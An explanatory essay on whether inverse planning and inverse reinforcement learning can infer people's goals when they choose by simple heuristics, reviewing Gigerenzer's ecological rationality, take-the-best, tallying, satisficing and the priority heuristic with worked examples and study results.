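# Can inverse planning recover goals from people who choose by simple heuristics?

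## What do inverse planning and ecological rationality each claim?

Inverse planning is a way to infer what people want from what they do. It starts with a model of how people choose, usually one in which they pick good means to their ends most of the time, and uses that model to find goals that would explain the observed choices. Cognitive scientists use it to explain how people work out one another's goals, and computer scientists use closely related methods to build machines that learn what their users want.

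Psychologists who research ecological rationality, most prominently Gerd Gigerenzer, study how people choose. They hold that people mostly rely on simple rules that ignore much of the available information, and that how well a rule works depends on where a person uses it. If they are right, inverse planning infers goals by running backwards a model that did not produce the choices.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

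Suppose a woman buys lunch near her office every weekday and can choose between a burger place, a noodle shop and a canteen. Her reward function represents what she wants by giving a number to each action or outcome. It might give two points for a burger and one for noodles, and subtract something for walking in the rain. Her policy is what she does, or how likely she is to do each thing, in every situation. For example, she might buy burgers on dry days and go to the canteen on wet ones. Her planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, including all its shortcuts and errors. An onlooker sees only some of what she does and has to guess the rest of her policy, her reward function and her planner.

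Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Ng and Russell's 2000 definition of the task as determining "the reward function being optimized" from measurements of an actor's behaviour over time. This definition assumes that the actor is optimizing a reward function.

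Inverse planning is the Bayesian form of the same inference. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it as Bayes' rule over goals:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the probability of a goal given the observed actions. The last factor is the probability of that goal before any actions are observed. The middle factor is the probability that someone with that goal would take these actions in this environment, and computing it requires a planner. Baker and colleagues base their planner on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the principle of rationality, the expectation that people tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs.

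People plainly do not always do so, and the usual allowance for this is the noisy-optimal model, also called Boltzmann rationality. Better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value counts later consequences as well as immediate ones. Dividing by the total over all available actions turns the right-hand side into probabilities. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1, and the person becomes a perfect maximiser. The woman who values burgers at two and noodles at one will choose burgers 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 95 per cent if β is 3.

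When the model is used to infer her values from her choices, β also determines how strong the evidence from a single choice is. Suppose an onlooker thinks it equally likely that she values burgers at two and noodles at one, or the reverse, and assumes β is 1. One burger lunch raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73 per cent, and five in a row raise it above 99 per cent if each lunch is an independent choice. The onlooker would be certain after one lunch if β were infinite, but would learn nothing from all five if it were zero.

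Baker and colleagues open with another woman, who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, or have changed her mind, or have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Their simplest model allows a person one fixed goal, so only a low β can explain a path that strays from the shortest route. Richer models let the goal change on the way, or let the person pursue a subgoal first. How much behaviour counts as "noise" therefore depends on which goals the modeller has allowed.

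To test the models, they showed sixteen people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked destinations, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each destination was. The viewers' ratings followed the Bayesian calculation closely. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, viewers gave a lower rating to the destination that the gap would have been a short cut to, since a dot heading there would have gone through. The model that allowed goals to change matched the ratings best, ahead of a rule of thumb that the dot is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards. This is good evidence about how observers infer goals, but it doesn't show whether people actually plan the way the viewers assumed the dots did, because the experimenters chose every destination and route themselves.

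That question matters most when a machine acts on what it infers. In an assistance game, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward function without knowing it, and learns about it from the person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave both players the same reward but let only the human observe the parameters that determine it. They proved that the two can play optimally using policies that depend only on the current state and the machine's belief about those parameters. Under such policies, what the machine has seen the person do affects its actions through that belief, so mistakes in interpreting the person's behaviour carry over into the help it gives. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends this setup to an environment with roughly 10^400 possible settings of the reward parameters, compared with about ten in earlier studies. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also starts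 from an objective that the human knows and the robot at first does not. In all of these formulations, the human's policy takes the reward parameters as an input.

### Choosing by simple rules

Since the 1950s, Herbert Simon had criticised economic theory's model of the optimal chooser, who knows every option, foresees every consequence and works out the best choice. He wanted a conception of rationality fitted to the information and computing power that real organisms have, which he called bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he argued that a chess player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe to work out the best move exactly, and that it would be odd to expect everyday problems to be much easier. He proposed satisficing instead of maximising. The chooser looks through the options and takes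 the first one that reaches a preset level of acceptability.

Suppose the woman at lunch satisfices. Five days running, she leaves the building, comes to the burger place first, finds it good enough and goes in. These lunches show only that she finds burgers good enough, and she might like noodles much better. Yet the calculation above gave a probability of more than 99 per cent that she prefers burgers to noodles.

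Simon's second theme was the environment. Todd and Gigerenzer (2020) open *The Ecological Rationality of Situations* with his image of a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the structure of the task environment and the other is the actor's computational capabilities. Nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying only one blade. Todd and Gigerenzer complain that most psychology does just that, explaining behaviour by traits, preferences or abilities and leaving out the environment.

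They define a fast-and-frugal heuristic as a decision rule that ignores part of the information and has explicit steps for search, stopping and choice. It uses cues, which are pieces of information about the options, and researchers judge its success against a criterion, an outside standard such as a correct answer or a caught ball. The adaptive toolbox is the set of heuristics a person or institution can use, built up by evolution and learning. A heuristic's ecological rationality is its fit with the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. In a noncompensatory environment, for example, no combination of less important cues can outweigh a more important one, so a person loses nothing by stopping at the most important cue that separates the options.

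Todd and Gigerenzer give "trust your doctor" as an example of a simple heuristic. It saves patients a great deal of reading, and it serves them well where doctors understand health statistics and have no motive except the patient's good. The same rule serves them badly where doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits or to earn fees, so how well it works depends on the environment. An onlooker who saw a patient agree to one scan after another, and inferred a strong desire for scans, would be mistaking the effect of the doctor's incentives for the patient's own desire.

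Todd and Gigerenzer argue that it can be rational to ignore information under uncertainty, which they distinguish from risk. In a situation of risk, such as a lottery, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, so the best choice can be calculated. Under uncertainty, the chooser cannot know what may happen or how likely it is, so no calculation yields the best choice. They argue that a simple rule that leaves information out can then predict as well as a complicated one, or better, if it suits its environment.

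Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky also put heuristics at the centre of their work, from the early 1970s, but became known for arguing that heuristics lead people into error. They gave people problems with a correct answer and recorded how the replies departed from it. In one problem, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in a night-time accident was blue. Asked for the probability that the cab was blue, people most often said 80 per cent. The answer by Bayes' rule is about 41 per cent, because in a hundred such accidents the witness would correctly report 12 blue cabs and mistake 17 green ones for blue. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people neglect base rates, and researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme went on to name many more errors of this kind.

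Gigerenzer objects that the programme counts every bias as a mistake, when a bias that suits its environment can make a judgement more accurate. He and others have also disputed some of the experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a replication of another base-rate problem in which participants drew the descriptions blindly from an urn, so they could see that the sampling was random, and they no longer neglected base rates. Todd and Gigerenzer add that the programme seldom defines its heuristics precisely, and that it shows people misapplying them in settings designed to mislead.

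The dispute seems to be substantive, although Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that it was merely terminological. It involves two standards for good judgement, coherence and accuracy. A person's judgements are coherent if they obey logic, probability theory and the axioms of utility, and accurate if they turn out to be right about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can meet either standard without the other, and meeting one may get in the way of meeting the other. Gigerenzer's side also needs some coherence, according to the encyclopedia, because a heuristic that uses cues in order of their validity requires a consistent ordering.

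The two schools suggest different pictures of the person whose goals an observer is trying to infer. If a bias is a departure from a norm, it is natural to imagine someone with definite preferences whose choices are distorted by biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) take this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, where the simulated people have a utility function but also hold false beliefs and are pulled too strongly towards immediate rewards. A fast-and-frugal heuristic is harder to treat this way, because the person using it never makes a calculation of value that a bias could distort.

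Engineers have a practical reason to stay close to the rational model. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, observe that a theory of rational choice applies to any new situation once the utilities are known, whereas a list of heuristics gives little guidance on which one a person will use there. They favour a middle course, resource rationality, which holds that people use their limited time and computation as well as possible. Todd and Gigerenzer would answer that the environment determines which heuristic a person uses. They cite experiments in which people switch rules as the cues or the time pressure change, but they concede that nobody has yet fully worked out how people select a heuristic.

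### Where the two collide

Each side has a formula for behaviour. Todd and Gigerenzer adapt theirs from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who wrote behaviour as a function of person and environment, and they put the adaptive toolbox in the person's place:

B = f(AT, E)

The other comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, who treat the planner p as a function that takes in a reward function R and gives out a policy:

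policy = p(R)

Here the only explicit input is what the person wants, and the environment is implicit, as the world in which the planner operates. Todd and Gigerenzer's formula includes the environment explicitly but has no term for reward. If what the person wants changes while the toolbox and environment stay the same, the formula gives the same behaviour, unless the toolbox somehow already included those wants.

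The omission matters in a case that Todd and Gigerenzer describe. Records from families in Syracuse, New York, show that parents of three or more children spend less time over the years on the middle ones than on the eldest and the youngest, and that the gap widens with the spacing between births. Parents who divide their time equally among the children at home will produce this pattern, even though it looks like favouritism. If three children arrive three years apart, each stays for eighteen years, and the parents have the same number of hours to give every year, then the eldest and the youngest each have three years alone with the parents and receive the equivalent of 8.5 years of undivided care. The middle child never has the parents alone and receives 7. With births one year apart, the figures are about 6.8 and 6.3.

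An inverse planner given only the total time each child received, with goals defined over those totals, would infer that the parents favour their eldest and youngest children. Given each evening's division of time, it would infer that they prefer equality, which is much nearer the truth. The case therefore damages inverse planning less than it first appears to, and mainly shows how much the inferred goal depends on which outcomes the modeller attaches rewards to. Todd and Gigerenzer's formula contains no goals, but they write of "an equality motive" that the rule implements, and elsewhere of heuristics as a way to achieve "our desired ends".

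Three challenges to inferring goals from such people follow, and each would need a different answer.

The process model may be misspecified, meaning that the person has a goal but the planner the method assumes did not produce the behaviour. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict the smoking very well and still miss what the smoker values. Todd and Gigerenzer ask whether much of what researchers have attributed to noise is the regular output of heuristics in particular settings. If so, replacing the noisy-optimal planner in Bayes' rule with a model of the heuristic should improve the inference.

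It may be impossible to separate a person's goals from how they choose. A better planner helps only if we can tell which planner is right, and behaviour may not reveal that. A woman who buys burgers every day would behave the same way whether she loved burgers and chose well or detested them and chose perversely. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Even complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation therefore leaves the reward function open. This is a problem of identifiability, the question of whether unlimited data would single out one reward function. Solving it requires something beyond observation, such as an assumption about which kinds of planner people have.

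There may be no goal to find. Suppose the woman joins whichever queue her colleagues are in. Her lunches then depend on that rule and the options on the street, and it is unclear whether she assigns any values to burgers and noodles. The rule does serve a purpose, perhaps company at lunch or perhaps only getting the choice over with, but it is also unclear whether she holds that purpose herself. A method designed to return a reward function will still return one for her. Better psychology would describe her rule more exactly, and stronger assumptions would pick out one reward function from the many that fit her choices, but if she has no such values, neither would make that function a description of what she wants. An assistance game would then lack its starting point, a person who knows the objective.

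## How do fast-and-frugal heuristics work, and where do they succeed?

To infer a person's goal from a choice made by heuristic, an observer needs to know exactly how the heuristic produces that choice. Psychologists who study these heuristics write them as procedures that a computer could run. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, build each one from a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. Researchers mostly test the heuristics on questions with a right answer, such as which of two cities is larger, so they know in advance that the person's goal is to answer correctly.

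### Four rules, step by step

Take-the-best is a rule for choosing between two options. The person checks cues in order of validity, which is the share of correct answers a cue gives when it separates the options:

validity = R / (R + W)

R is the number of right inferences from that cue alone, and W is the number of wrong ones. The person stops at the first cue that favours one option, picks that option and ignores the remaining cues. If no cue separates the two options, the person guesses. The recognition heuristic comes before these steps. If the person has heard of only one option, and things people have heard of tend to score higher, the person picks that option without checking any cues.

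A person who uses tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the option with more. They need to know beforehand whether each cue counts for or against an option, but not how valid the cue is.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates take-the-best with the question of which of two American cities has more homeless people per head. These are its data for four cities, with the most valid cue at the top. A 1 means the cue points towards more homelessness.

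| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low vacancy rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Homeless per million* | *10,526* | *6,618* | *5,024* | *2,671* |

Someone using take-the-best on Los Angeles and Chicago checks rent control, finds it only in Los Angeles, and answers Los Angeles. Chicago and New Orleans tie on rent control, so they check the vacancy rate and answer Chicago. Los Angeles and New York tie on five cues and differ only on public housing. Over the six possible pairs, they check an average of two cues per pair and get five pairs right. They get New York and Chicago wrong because rent control favors the wrong city.

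Tallying gives Los Angeles 6, New York 5, Chicago 4 and New Orleans 3. It gives the same answers for all six pairs, including the mistake, but the person has to check six cues each time.

The rules can also disagree. Suppose one city has only rent control from the list, and another has everything else on it. Take-the-best picks the first city, and tallying picks the second by five to one. The table contains no pairs like this one, which an observer would need to tell which rule someone uses.

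The order of the cues matters too. Psychologists in the 1960s reported that people give base rates too much weight, and Kahneman and Tversky later reported that people neglect them. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that take-the-best can produce both results. If the base rate is one of the cues, a person who checks it early will seem to overweight it, and a person who stops before reaching it will seem to neglect it.

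A fast-and-frugal tree sorts cases into categories by asking yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. At least one answer to each question ends the search. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues designed the example in Todd and Gigerenzer's précis, which sorts heart attack patients by risk. A patient whose systolic blood pressure drops below 91 is at high risk, and the doctor asks nothing else. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk. An older patient is at high risk if their heart is beating abnormally fast, and at low risk if not. The tree classified patients more accurately than some much more complex statistical methods, although finding a good tree can take a lot of computation.

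The exits of such a tree also reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse. If doctors skipped the last question and treated every older patient as high risk, they would miss fewer people in danger but give expensive care to more people who did not need it. Someone who knew the tree could therefore learn something about how its designers weighed the two errors, but the doctor following it may weigh them differently.

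Simon's satisficing rule limits the search for options as well as the search for information about them. Suppose three flats are worth 5, 7 and 9 to a tenant who takes the first flat worth at least 6. She takes the one worth 7 if she views them in that order and the one worth 9 if she views them in reverse, though her preferences are the same. She also has to set that threshold, called her aspiration level, and Todd and Gigerenzer concede that this can take so much deliberation that some kinds of satisficing are not fast or frugal. In their simulations of people looking for a partner, much slower rules came closer to the optimum, but simple ways of learning an aspiration level did nearly as well. When the pool of candidates was shrinking, it helped to settle on a level quickly.

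### When one cue does the work of many

The usual benchmark for these rules is a weighted sum, in which every cue counts in proportion to its importance. For options A and B,

score(A) − score(B) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ

where each w is the weight of a cue and each Δ is A's value on that cue minus B's. Suppose that all the weights are positive and that they run from largest to smallest.

Option A dominates option B if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. A then scores higher than B under any positive weights. Tallying also chooses A, and so does take-the-best, whatever order the person checks the cues in. Los Angeles dominates the three other cities in the table, and New York dominates New Orleans.

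Cumulative dominance is weaker and more common. With three cues, the difference in scores can also be written as

(w₁ − w₂)Δ₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(Δ₁ + Δ₂) + w₃(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)

The weights fall from left to right, so none of the weight terms is negative. If no running total of the Δs is negative either, B cannot win, and A wins outright if at least one product is positive. The sizes of the weights don't matter as long as their order is right. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* compares two piles of coins. One has six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the other has three, five and one, respectively. Counting from the most valuable coin down, the running totals are 6 against 3, 10 against 8 and 12 against 9, so someone who knew only which coins were worth more could still pick the more valuable pile.

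The two remaining pairs of cities show cumulative dominance. The running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 for New York over Chicago, and 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for Chicago over New Orleans. Take-the-best and tallying therefore agreed on every pair, and no weighted sum with this order of importance could have avoided the mistake about Chicago.

Take-the-best makes the same choice as a weighted sum for every possible pair if the cues are all yes-or-no and each weight exceeds the sum of those after it, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose the first cue on which A and B differ favours A, so take-the-best chooses A. The weighted sum also chooses A, because even if every later cue favours B, their combined weight is smaller than the weight of that first cue.

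The proof works only for yes-or-no cues. If the first cue is instead floor area, a house that is one square metre larger gains only a small lead, which a large difference on a later cue can overturn.

This equivalence limits what can be inferred from choices. Weights of 100, 10, 3 and 1 also meet the condition, and they produce exactly the same choices as 8, 4, 2 and 1. An inverse planner that assumes a weighted sum would therefore predict a take-the-best user perfectly but could infer only the order of the cues. Any specific ratio it reported between their weights would come from its own assumptions. Beyond finite lists of yes-or-no cues, ordinary utilities may be unable to represent a strict order of importance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such orderings violate the Archimedean axiom of expected utility theory, which rules out preferring one thing infinitely more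 than another.

The same mathematics applies to what people want. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, analysed deterministic elimination by aspects, in which a person goes through the desirable features in order of importance and drops the options that lack them. *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice* explains why such rules can maximise utility. They pick a cumulatively dominant option whenever there is one, and that option has the highest utility if utility is a weighted sum of the features. In those cases, an observer who wrongly assumed that the person was maximising utility would still predict the choice correctly.

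Redundant cues also favour rules that stop early, because the unchecked cues mostly repeat the ones already checked. The cues "high unemployment" and "high poverty" have the same values in all four cities above, so checking both adds nothing to checking one.

The number of cues also affects which heuristic is more accurate. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce when there are no more cues than the base-2 logarithm of the number of objects. For example, eight objects need at least three yes-or-no cues for each to have a unique profile. Researchers showed by exhaustive counting that take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most scarce environments with fewer than a thousand objects. Tallying becomes more accurate as cues are added, because later cues can make up for mistakes in earlier ones. It would make no mistakes if every possible imperfect cue were available.

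### The contest of 1999

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rules on 20 real data sets, with criteria that included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity and school drop-out rates. The data sets had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. The researchers compared take-the-best and tallying with multiple regression, which estimates the best-fitting weight for every cue, and with a rule called minimalist, which works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. They scored each strategy first on the data it had learned from (fitting) and then on new cases (prediction). Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages, on which guessing would score 50 per cent:

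| Strategy | Cues checked | Correct in fitting | Correct in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate on the data it was fitted to, but its accuracy fell by nine points on new cases, while the accuracy of each simple rule fell by four. Take-the-best was the most accurate on new cases, and it used less than a third of the information.

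The lead is small, however, and ordinary regression is not hard to beat on small data sets. Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe another comparison on the same 20 problems, in which a Bayesian network that estimated how the cues depended on one another predicted up to three points better than take-the-best on average. Naive Bayes, which treats the cues as independent, fell between the two. Someone who ignores most of the information can therefore do about as well as good statistical methods, which is surprising, but these comparisons don't show that ignoring information beats the best available method.

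In 2013, Şimşek asked how often natural environments have the helpful structures. She collected 51 data sets, including the 20 from the contest, and trained a stronger kind of regression that penalises large weights to avoid overfitting small samples. On average, one option dominated or tied with the other in 25 per cent of pairs, and cumulative dominance held in 58 per cent. When she split every numerical cue at its median to make it yes-or-no, these figures rose to 51 and 87 per cent.

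Noncompensatory weights were much rarer. On average, only 17 per cent of the models with yes-or-no cues had them, and in 32 of the 51 data sets hardly any did. Yet choosing by the first cue that separated two options gave the same result as the full weighted sum in 83 per cent of pairs with the original cues, and in 93 per cent with yes-or-no cues. The theorem's condition guarantees the same result for every possible pair, but in real pairs the lesser cues seldom all favour the option that the first cue ranks lower.

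The comparison favours the simple rules in two ways. Splitting cues at the median discards information, and the regression's average accuracy fell from 79 to 74 per cent. The one-cue rule also took its cue order from the trained regression, so the test shows how well a person could do with a good order but not how they would find one. Even so, the one-cue rule reached a median of 96 per cent of the regression's accuracy on the original cues, and nearly all of it on the yes-or-no versions.

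### How less information can give better predictions

The contest result looks like a paradox, since regression had all the information that take-the-best used and more. The usual explanation divides the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, taken over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is variation that no method can predict.

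Suppose a baker wants to estimate the average daily demand for a loaf. The true average is 20, with a standard deviation of 6. If she averages two days' sales, her estimate has no bias and a variance of 36/2 = 18. If she ignores her sales and always guesses 17, her estimate has no variance and a squared bias of 9, so its expected squared error is half as large. The two methods are equally accurate with four days of sales, when the variance of the average is also 9. With more than four days, averaging is more accurate.

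When regression has to estimate many weights from few cases, its estimates are sensitive to accidents in the sample. Tallying fixes the weights in advance, which Collins explains in *Model complexity* makes it biased but less sensitive to those accidents. Take-the-best estimates only the order in which to check the cues, and ignores how the cues depend on one another. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a test with 83 German cities and nine cues, in which researchers tried all 362,880 possible cue orders and kept the best one for half of the cities. On the other half, that order predicted less accurately than simply ordering the cues by validity.

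Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton made the case for heuristics in terms of bias and variance in 2009. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) use this argument against the traditional view that heuristics are second-best solutions that save effort but sacrifice accuracy. The argument depends on how much experience a person has. Variance shrinks as the sample grows but bias doesn't, so a person with enough experience of a stable environment would do better with a more flexible method.

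Knowing less can also improve accuracy when there is no sampling error. Suppose a person is asked which of two cities is larger. If she recognises only one, choosing it is right 80 per cent of the time. If she recognises both, she uses what else she knows and is right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who recognises all of ten cities therefore gets 60 per cent of the pairs right. Someone who recognises five can use recognition in 25 of the 45 pairs, guesses in the 10 where she recognises neither city, and relies on other knowledge in the 10 where she recognises both. She gets 69 per cent right.

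The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that any of this applies to social life, where other people respond to what one does. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he wrote. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, reply that uncertainty favours simple rules and is greatest when others act strategically. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, is sure to be a best reply only if the opponent plays it too. A simpler rule is to treat the opponent's moves as equally likely and take the action with the highest average payoff. This is a fair point against game theory's ideal player, but it largely doesn't address Sterelny's example of detecting a liar.

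### How people select a rule

If every heuristic suits only some environments, a person also needs a way to choose among heuristics. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn this by reinforcement. Each strategy has an expectancy q, which reflects how well it has paid so far, and the person uses strategies in proportion to their expectancies:

P(strategy i) = qᵢ / (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

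The payoff from each decision then adds to the expectancy of the strategy that produced it. If take-the-best has an expectancy of 40 and a weighted sum has 10, the person uses take-the-best 80 per cent of the time. If the environment then changes so that only the weighted sum earns points, at one per correct answer, the person has to earn 30 points with it before the two strategies are equally likely. *The importance of learning when making inferences* uses the theory to explain why participants in one experiment adapted slowly when the environment changed.

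In a study by Rieskamp and Otto, described by Gigerenzer and colleagues, people acted as bank consultants and used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. At first, about 30 per cent of their answers fitted take-the-best. The participants then received feedback. For one group, it followed take-the-best about 90 per cent of the time, and for the other, it followed a weighted sum equally often. Answers that fitted take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second, although nobody had told the participants about either rule.

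The learning rule assigns reward to strategies rather than to cities or companies. What a person wants therefore affects which strategy they keep using, but they then apply that strategy to each choice without weighing what they want. Feelings may also affect which strategy people use, in addition to payoffs. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Simple Heuristics* page reports that people are more likely to use a strategy that ignores probabilities when the outcomes arouse strong feelings, as medical side effects do, than when they stand to lose money. An observer who used someone's choices about drug risks to predict their choices about financial risks could therefore be wrong.

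Some philosophers and computer scientists think the selection problem is much harder than this work suggests. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) define a toolbox as a set of fast-and-frugal trees plus a selector, also a simple tree, that picks one for each situation. They measure ecological rationality as the share of situations in which the toolbox produces a satisfactory action. Evolution or learning must find a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum share.

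They prove that this problem is NP-hard. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve every case of it in polynomial time. With 10 actions and 40 events that could serve as cues, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ possible toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Size alone wouldn't make the search intractable, so the proof compares it with a known hard puzzle, which is to find a few points in a network so that every other point is next to one of them. Finding a few cues that together cover every situation calling for a certain action is much the same task.

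The result holds for any minimum above zero, even with only two actions or one heuristic in the toolbox, and even if a good toolbox is certain to exist. It also holds if the environment changes one small step at a time, because a small change may require rebuilding the whole toolbox. Rich and colleagues note that Gigerenzer's school has used the same kind of proof to dismiss Bayesian models of the mind.

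The school can partly answer this objection with Todd and Gigerenzer's argument that simple rules carry over to new situations because they contain so little detail, so people don't need a separate rule for every environment. The number of options and the kinds of cue available also limit which rules a person could use. Defenders could add that the proof concerns the worst case, and that the search may be easier in real environments. Rich and colleagues accept this possibility, but say the school must then specify which features of real environments make the search manageable, and prove that they do. They also point out that in the best-known successes, researchers picked both the task and the environment.

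The consultants in the loan experiment had an easier problem than the one in the proof. They repeated one task, and once feedback began, they learned after each answer whether they were right. The experiment makes it plausible that people can learn which of a few rules to use under those conditions. It does not explain how they would find suitable rules for choosing a career or a spouse, where feedback is slow and few people get many attempts. Hertwig and colleagues still list among the field's challenges whether the mind can adapt to the structure of its environment without such feedback.

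## Do people choose by these heuristics?

The contests over cities and house prices showed how well take-the-best predicts, but not whether people use it. Inverse planning has the wrong model only where people do choose this way. It is hard to test whether they do, because take-the-best and a weighted sum usually pick the same option. Psychologists therefore give people choices on which the two rules disagree, or hide the information and record what people look up before choosing.

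### Judging by cues

Bröder (2000), in *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the "Take-the-Best" Heuristic*, ran four experiments with 210 participants. The first ruled out the idea that everyone uses take-the-best. Bröder could classify up to 28 per cent of participants as users of the rule in the second experiment and 53 per cent in the third. The fourth suggested that people switch to the rule when they have to pay for information.

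Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003), in *Empirical tests of a fast-and-frugal heuristic*, had people buy cues about two companies before choosing between their shares. Most participants did not buy every cue, but only a third searched, stopped and chose exactly as take-the-best prescribes. Many others kept buying cues after finding one that distinguished the companies. They may have been adding up the evidence, or may only have wanted reassurance about a choice they had already made.

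Deadlines also push people towards simpler rules. *Heuristics Unveiled* (Georgalos and Nabil, 2023) describes experiments by John Payne and colleagues in which people under time pressure looked at less information and compared the options one attribute at a time. *How to study cognitive decision algorithms* (2010) concludes that strict tests have led to a more critical view of the proposed heuristics and their scope. That seems fair, because many people ignore information when it is costly or time is short, but fewer follow any one published rule exactly.

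### A heuristic for gambles

Inverse planning is mostly meant for choices that express preferences, unlike questions about companies and cities, which have right answers. Psychologists have studied such choices largely with gambles, and their leading model is cumulative prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's modification of expected utility theory. It transforms each amount of money with one curve and each probability with another, then multiplies the results and adds up the products. Five adjustable numbers set the shape of the curves. Someone who chose this way would still attach a value to every gamble, so an inverse planner could use the theory as its model of how people choose.

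Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), proposed a rule without any such values. To choose between two gambles that each offer two possible gains, a person takes these steps:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely.
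3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

The person rounds the tenth in the first step to the nearest "prominent" number, which is a power of ten, or half or double a power of ten. For losses, the person considers the smallest loss first, then its probability, then the largest loss.

Brandstätter and colleagues based the order partly on earlier findings that outcomes weigh more than probabilities and that people try to avoid the worst result. To settle what comes second, they gave 41 students four pairs of gambles with the same worst outcome. On average, 81 per cent chose the better chance of winning rather than the bigger prize. They took the threshold of a tenth from the decimal number system and call it a first, crude estimate.

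The rule reproduces a well-known puzzling pattern of choices. Most people (80 per cent) prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but most (65 per cent) also prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Let u be the utility of money, with u(0) = 0. The first choice requires u(3,000) to be more than four fifths of u(4,000), and the second requires it to be less, so no utility function allows both.

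The priority heuristic predicts both choices. In the first pair, the worst outcomes are 3,000 and 0. This gap is much larger than a tenth of 4,000, which is 400 and rounds to 500, so the person stops and takes the certain money. In the second pair, both worst outcomes are 0, and their probabilities of 75 and 80 per cent are too close to decide the choice, so the person picks the option with the larger prize.

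Brandstätter and colleagues tested whether the rule predicted the majority choice in 260 problems that other researchers had published. For prospect theory, they used parameter values fitted to other sets of problems and averaged the results.

| Problems | Number | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gambles (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) | 14 | 100% | 64% |
| Five-outcome lotteries (Lopes and Oden, 1999) | 90 | 87% | 73% |
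| Gambles against sure amounts (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) | 56 | 89% | 79% |
| Randomly generated gambles (Erev and colleagues, 2002) | 100 | 85% | 82% |
| All | 260 | 87% | 77% |

None of these researchers had designed their problems to suit the priority heuristic, and some had designed theirs to demonstrate prospect theory's strengths. Borrowing parameters is also a reasonable guard against overfitting, but it makes prospect theory's score depend heavily on which parameters are borrowed. On the random gambles, the theory got 89 per cent right with one set of parameters and 75 per cent with another. When researchers fitted it to the same problems it had to explain, it got between 87 and 99 per cent right.

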